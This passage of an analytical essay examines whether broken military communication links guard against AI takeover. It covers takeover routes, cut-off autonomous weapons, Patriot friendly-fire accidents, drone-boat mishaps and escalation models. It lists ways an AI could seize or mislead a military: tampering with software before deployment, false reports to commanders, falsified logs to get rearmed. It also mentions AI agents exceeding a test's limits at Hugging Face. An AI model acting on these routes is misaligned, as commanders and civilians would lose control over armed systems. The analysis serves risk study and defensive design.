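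A false alarm would also do more harm to an army. If an automatic monitor checked each of 1,000 armed platforms every hour, and wrongly raised the alarm once in 100,000 checks, it would raise a false alarm about every four days. An army could tolerate shutting down one drone that often, but not its whole network during a war, and an enemy would try to cause more alarms. Commanders would soon want a person to approve any large shutdown, which would take time and require a working link to that person.

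### Which routes to a takeover remain open

Broken links would hinder some kinds of takeover much more than others:

| Route | Effect of broken links |
|---|---|
| Directing a long campaign from one headquarters | Strong obstacle, if even short orders can't get through |
| Seizing a capital with a few units before a war | None, since the links still work |
| Seizing it during a war that is far away | Little, and loyal units at the front may not learn of it in time |
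| Issuing a plan before the links fail | Little in the first hours, and more as events overtake the plan |
| Influencing software before deployment | The influence remains, and operators can't correct it |
| Misleading commanders with false reports | New reports don't arrive, but commanders can't check the old ones either |
| Paralysing an army so that it can't resist | They help the usurper |

Broken links protect against an AI that has made no preparations and has to direct most of a force through a long war. But an AI capable of capturing a military network would probably recognize that this was the hardest way to use it. Jamming therefore deserves little weight as a safeguard, though with luck it might stop a particular attempt.

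Jamming is also a poor safeguard against a takeover because it happens during a war, the enemy chooses where, and it blocks a recall as readily as an attack order. A government that wanted to limit what one controller could reach would need barriers that already exist in peacetime. For example, it could give each service its own update servers and keys, and let loyal commanders in any service send a recall that all the weapons would obey. A plotter could also use such a recall to disarm the defenders, so no single commander should be able to send it alone.

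## Whether cut-off autonomous platforms are a danger of their own

Commanders can't recall a weapon that has lost communications. It could attack the wrong target, keep fighting after its orders have changed, or pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Automated weapons have already done the first two. The third is still conjecture for weapons, though AI agents on ordinary computers have done something like it.

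### Mistakes, old orders and unwanted aims

These harms can look identical from outside. If a drone attacks a fire engine, it may have mistaken it for a missile launcher, it may be following an order that headquarters has since cancelled, or its software may be pursuing some other goal. One way to distinguish these cases is to ask what would have stopped the attack. Better recognition would have stopped the first and a working link would have stopped the second, but neither would have stopped an attack that served the software's own goal.

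Landmines and sea mines, the simplest machines that keep operating after a war, still kill people decades later. Human crews have also kept fighting after a war ended when news travelled slowly. In June 1865, the Confederate warship *Shenandoah* captured more than 20 American whaling ships in the far north Pacific, although Robert E. Lee had surrendered in April. Its captain stopped in August, when a British ship told him the war was over. An autonomous warship that accepted only authenticated orders would not have acted on the British ship's report.

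A cut-off weapon that pursued an aim nobody gave it would be misaligned. The AI agents that compromised Hugging Face's systems went beyond what their test was meant to allow, but they were connected programs in a data centre, so applying that experience to a cut-off weapon is an extrapolation. This worry mainly concerns platforms with more capable models than most of today's drones carry.

### Minutes, hours and weeks

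Fuel and ammunition limit a cut-off platform even if its software fails. But limits on where it may go and what it may attack usually exist only in software, so a fault or tampering could remove them.

The next table compares three platforms, using assumed figures for speed, endurance and weapons. It also assumes that every ten days, on average, something happens that would make commanders want to call off the mission.

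| Platform | Time alone | Distance it can travel | Attacks before rearming | Chance that its orders become outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone | 20 minutes at 100 km/h | 33 km | 1 | 0.1% |
| Loitering munition | 6 hours at 150 km/h | 900 km | 1 | 2.5% |
| Armed uncrewed vessel | 30 days at 10 km/h | 7,200 km | 8 | 95% |

A small drone can easily hit the wrong target, but it can do so only once, and its orders have little time to become outdated. If Ukraine's 9,000 drones a day each flew for 20 minutes, about 125 would be in the air at any moment. If a ceasefire began at noon, all of those drones would have landed or crashed by 12:20.

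An uncrewed vessel has far more time to go wrong because it can stay at sea for months. Naval Information Warfare Center Atlantic, a US Navy engineering centre, reports that one called Lightfish left South Carolina on June 30, 2025, and reached Portugal 71 days later, on September 9. People monitored and managed the voyage remotely, so it does not show how such a vessel would behave without contact.

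A weapon that waits in place needs hardly any fuel. A drone parked beside a road with its motors off can outlast one in the air by hours, and a mine can wait for decades. Governments addressed this problem at The Hague in 1907 by banning unanchored contact mines that stayed dangerous for more than an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. A similar timer would suit an armed vessel, but a navy that wants the vessel to patrol for a month will not want a one-hour limit.

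The main limit on a cut-off platform with its own aim is that, for now, it can't sustain a campaign for long without human help. After firing its eight missiles, the vessel in the table would need a port, and eventually a mechanic. The port's crew could refuse to service the vessel if they knew it had attacked the wrong ship. But if the vessel kept its own records and its software falsified them, the crew might rearm it. Automated depots would weaken this limit further.

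### Two friendly aircraft and a missile that didn't exist

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. Poor communications contributed to one accident, while in the other an order sent over a working link set off the launch.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first case. On March 23, 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because its transponder had lost power without warning the crew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men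 aboard.

The inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew lacked their own connection to headquarters. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also suspected that the poor connection had made it harder for them to obtain a set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.

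Isolation was only one of several contributing factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had, and the Tornado's descent happened to match them. The crew had also learned to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

After this accident, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how that precaution failed about a week later. Interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor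 searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

More links and more people didn't prevent this. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), military investigators concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged the jet. On either account, the command centre provided no independent check. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could create such false tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

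Patriot's rate of friendly fire depends on whether it is measured per flight or per engagement. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one per 20,000 flights but 18% of its 11 engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the 18% rate unacceptable. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, that rate would have been 0.2%.

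A weapon designed for heavy attack thus performs worst when there are few enemies and many friendly forces around. A ceasefire is the extreme case because no legitimate targets remain, so any shot is a mistake, even if the weapon has identified its target correctly.

*Machine Failing* puts much of the blame on how the Pentagon bought the software. Developers didn't test whether soldiers could handle the system until it was too late to change the design, and exercises had already shown problems with identifying friendly aircraft. It is therefore hard to treat the accidents simply as an argument for better links. They are good evidence that isolation can make a mistake more likely, but the software was older and had no modern AI, and the crew could see the screen and intervene.

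### A drone boat on a towline

In June 2025, an uncrewed boat in a US Navy test moved in a way that seemed deliberate. A support boat was towing the drone out of a harbour in California when the drone suddenly accelerated. Still tied to the support boat, the drone swerved back and forth in front of it and capsized it. The drone then turned and advanced towards the captain in the water. Another captain steered his boat between them, and a third boat picked the man up. He escaped serious injury, and the incident lasted three minutes. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reproduces this account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

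The cause was an accidental command. According to Manson, an operator on the dock had disabled the lock that kept the drone out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the drone had to stay 80 metres from every other object, which was presumably impossible on a towline. This may explain why it pulled and swerved, though Manson says it is still unclear why it turned back towards the captain. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* had earlier quoted a Navy spokesperson who also blamed an "inadvertent command".

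The drone was still connected to its operators, and the fault reached it through that link. But the captain towing it, who was in the most danger, had no way to take control. The programme later added a physical button to block accidental commands. A control on the machine is useful both when a link fails and when it delivers the wrong order, provided somebody is close enough to reach it.

*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Dawn, describes a collision that followed in July. One drone boat stalled during a test, and while officials tried to fix the software, another hit it, flew over its deck and landed in the water. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents involved human error and software failures, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Pentagon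 then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris says that it stands behind its product and that the operator who sent the June command didn't work for the company.

Neither accident shows what happens under jamming, and the reports give no evidence that either boat pursued a goal of its own. Manson adds that the Pentagon programme's creators weren't yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. But the accidents show that a safe-sounding rule, such as keeping a distance from other boats, can easily become dangerous in a situation its designers didn't expect.

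### Linked or cut off, human or machine

A platform's main danger depends on who decides as well as on whether it has a link.

| | A person decides | A machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Linked** | People act on the same false report or forged order | One false alarm or bad command sets off many weapons before anyone can react |
| **Cut off** | The crew acts on old or missing information | The weapon makes a mistake, or follows an old order, and nobody can stop it |

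The USS *Vincennes* was linked to another US warship and had people making its decisions when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew reported that the airliner was descending like an attacking fighter, when it was climbing. *Machine Failing* recounts one possible explanation, in which the error came from the link. The other warship was tracking the same airliner, and the shared system may have switched the airliner to that ship's track number. The old number then went to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land, so when the *Vincennes* crew asked about the old number, they would have received data on the wrong aircraft.

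Such accidents still happen. In December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was operating with and narrowly missed another, according to the Navy investigation described in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*.

The F/A-18 accident of 2003 belongs mostly under linked machines, because a person's order triggered an automatic launch he didn't intend. The Tornado accident belongs mostly under cut-off people, although the crew had a relay and largely accepted the computer's classification. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automated in practice. An army could therefore move a weapon from the left column to the right by training its operators less, without changing the weapon's software.

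A cut-off platform is the hardest to stop, but a linked one can do more damage because the same bad command can reach a thousand others. If the cut-off platforms are identical, a shared fault can make many of them commit the same mistake. Otherwise, the damage from each mistake is limited to what the weapons on one platform can do.

### How an accident could become a war

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines catastrophic harms as those that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. No drone with a conventional warhead can cause that much harm by itself. It could contribute to a catastrophe on that scale only if other people or machines reacted to what it did.

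In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre argues that militaries may have to automate decisions to keep up with faster opponents, even if the automated decisions are worse. He worries about how opposing machines will react to each other, since each side can test its own systems but not how they will interact with the enemy's. The result could be a "flash war", which he compares to the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused on stock markets. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too wildly, but warring armies have no outside authority that can pause the fighting.

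Whether a first shot leads to many more depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose every attack provokes $r$ further attacks on average. If $r$ is below 1, the expected total from one accidental attack is:

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The total is two attacks when $r$ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. When $r$ is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the fighting could continue until the weapons run out. A person can lower $r$ by asking whether the first shot was an accident. An officer can also lower it by understanding an order such as Scharre's example, to use force in self-defence "but don't start a war". Scharre doubts that AI systems will understand the consequences in the same way.

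When a platform loses its link, headquarters can no longer intervene, but the loss can also slow the spread of fighting, because a drone boat that can't report an attack can't summon the rest of its fleet. Designers can set a limit in advance, for example by letting a boat fire only two of its eight missiles until it regains contact. But the limit restrains only one side, and an enemy that knew about it might attack again after the boat had fired those two.

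The comparison with stock markets also has a weakness, because a trade takes less than a millisecond, while a drone at 100 km/h needs six minutes to fly 10 km. In many battles, people would have time to think between attacks if they had information and a working link. Scharre thinks warfare at the speed of stock trading may be decades away, but missile-defence crews already have only a minute or so to decide.

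Accidents spread out over time can still have strategic consequences, for example if a weapon hits something that matters far beyond the battlefield, such as a radar that warns of nuclear attack. If each wrong-target attack has an independent one in 1,000 chance of starting a wider war, ten of them carry a risk of about 1%, and 1,000 carry a risk of about 63%. Simultaneous failures add another danger because they can look deliberate. Three hundred drones malfunctioning over a border in the same hour look like an offensive, even though the same failures at a rate of one a day would look like bad equipment.

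An army can also do strategic damage to itself when it stops trusting a weapon. After the F/A-18 accident, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission. Patriot had destroyed at least eight of the nine missiles it engaged. By luck, there were no more to shoot down, so no city was hit for lack of Patriot's protection, and the harm was limited to the three deaths in the two accidents.

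### Small wars with powerful AI

Wars between smaller states, civil wars and proxy wars give such accidents more chances to spread. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August, ask whether these conflicts matter much less than war between great powers as a source of catastrophe. They express one route from a small war to a large one as a product:

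$$P = R_{\text{war}} \times R_{\text{involved}} \times R_{\text{escalate}} \times (1 - R_{\text{calm}})$$

The terms stand for the rate of small wars, the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that the fighting then escalates, and the chance that somebody calms it down. If leaders calmed 90% of crises instead of 95%, the risk would double even if the other terms stayed the same. Kempkey and colleagues note that during the Cold War, leaders often had hours to decide and could restrain the forces they sponsored. They think autonomous weapons could erode both advantages, but they judge only the direction of each effect and assign no precise numbers.

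They are much less sure that small wars would make people lose control of AI. They call this the most speculative part of their work and don't try to quantify it, but they describe three ways it could happen. Armies under pressure might deploy poorly aligned systems. Fragile states short of officials and officers might give AI more information and power. The confusion of war might make an AI's misbehaviour harder to notice and contain.

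All of this depends on smaller states and armed groups obtaining highly capable AI, which Kempkey and colleagues don't try to forecast. They also say the effects might be weak, for example because armies generally prefer weapons that behave predictably and because AI could help people monitor a conflict. Their paper is therefore a reason to study the question, but it adds little evidence that cut-off weapons will pursue aims of their own.

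Failures are also hard to notice and contain in much simpler weapons, though. Suppose a small country's drone loses its link and attacks a neighbour's border patrol. The country's government may not know where the drone is, can't call it back, and may have no record to prove that nobody ordered the attack. The neighbour has to decide how to respond before anyone can examine the wreckage.
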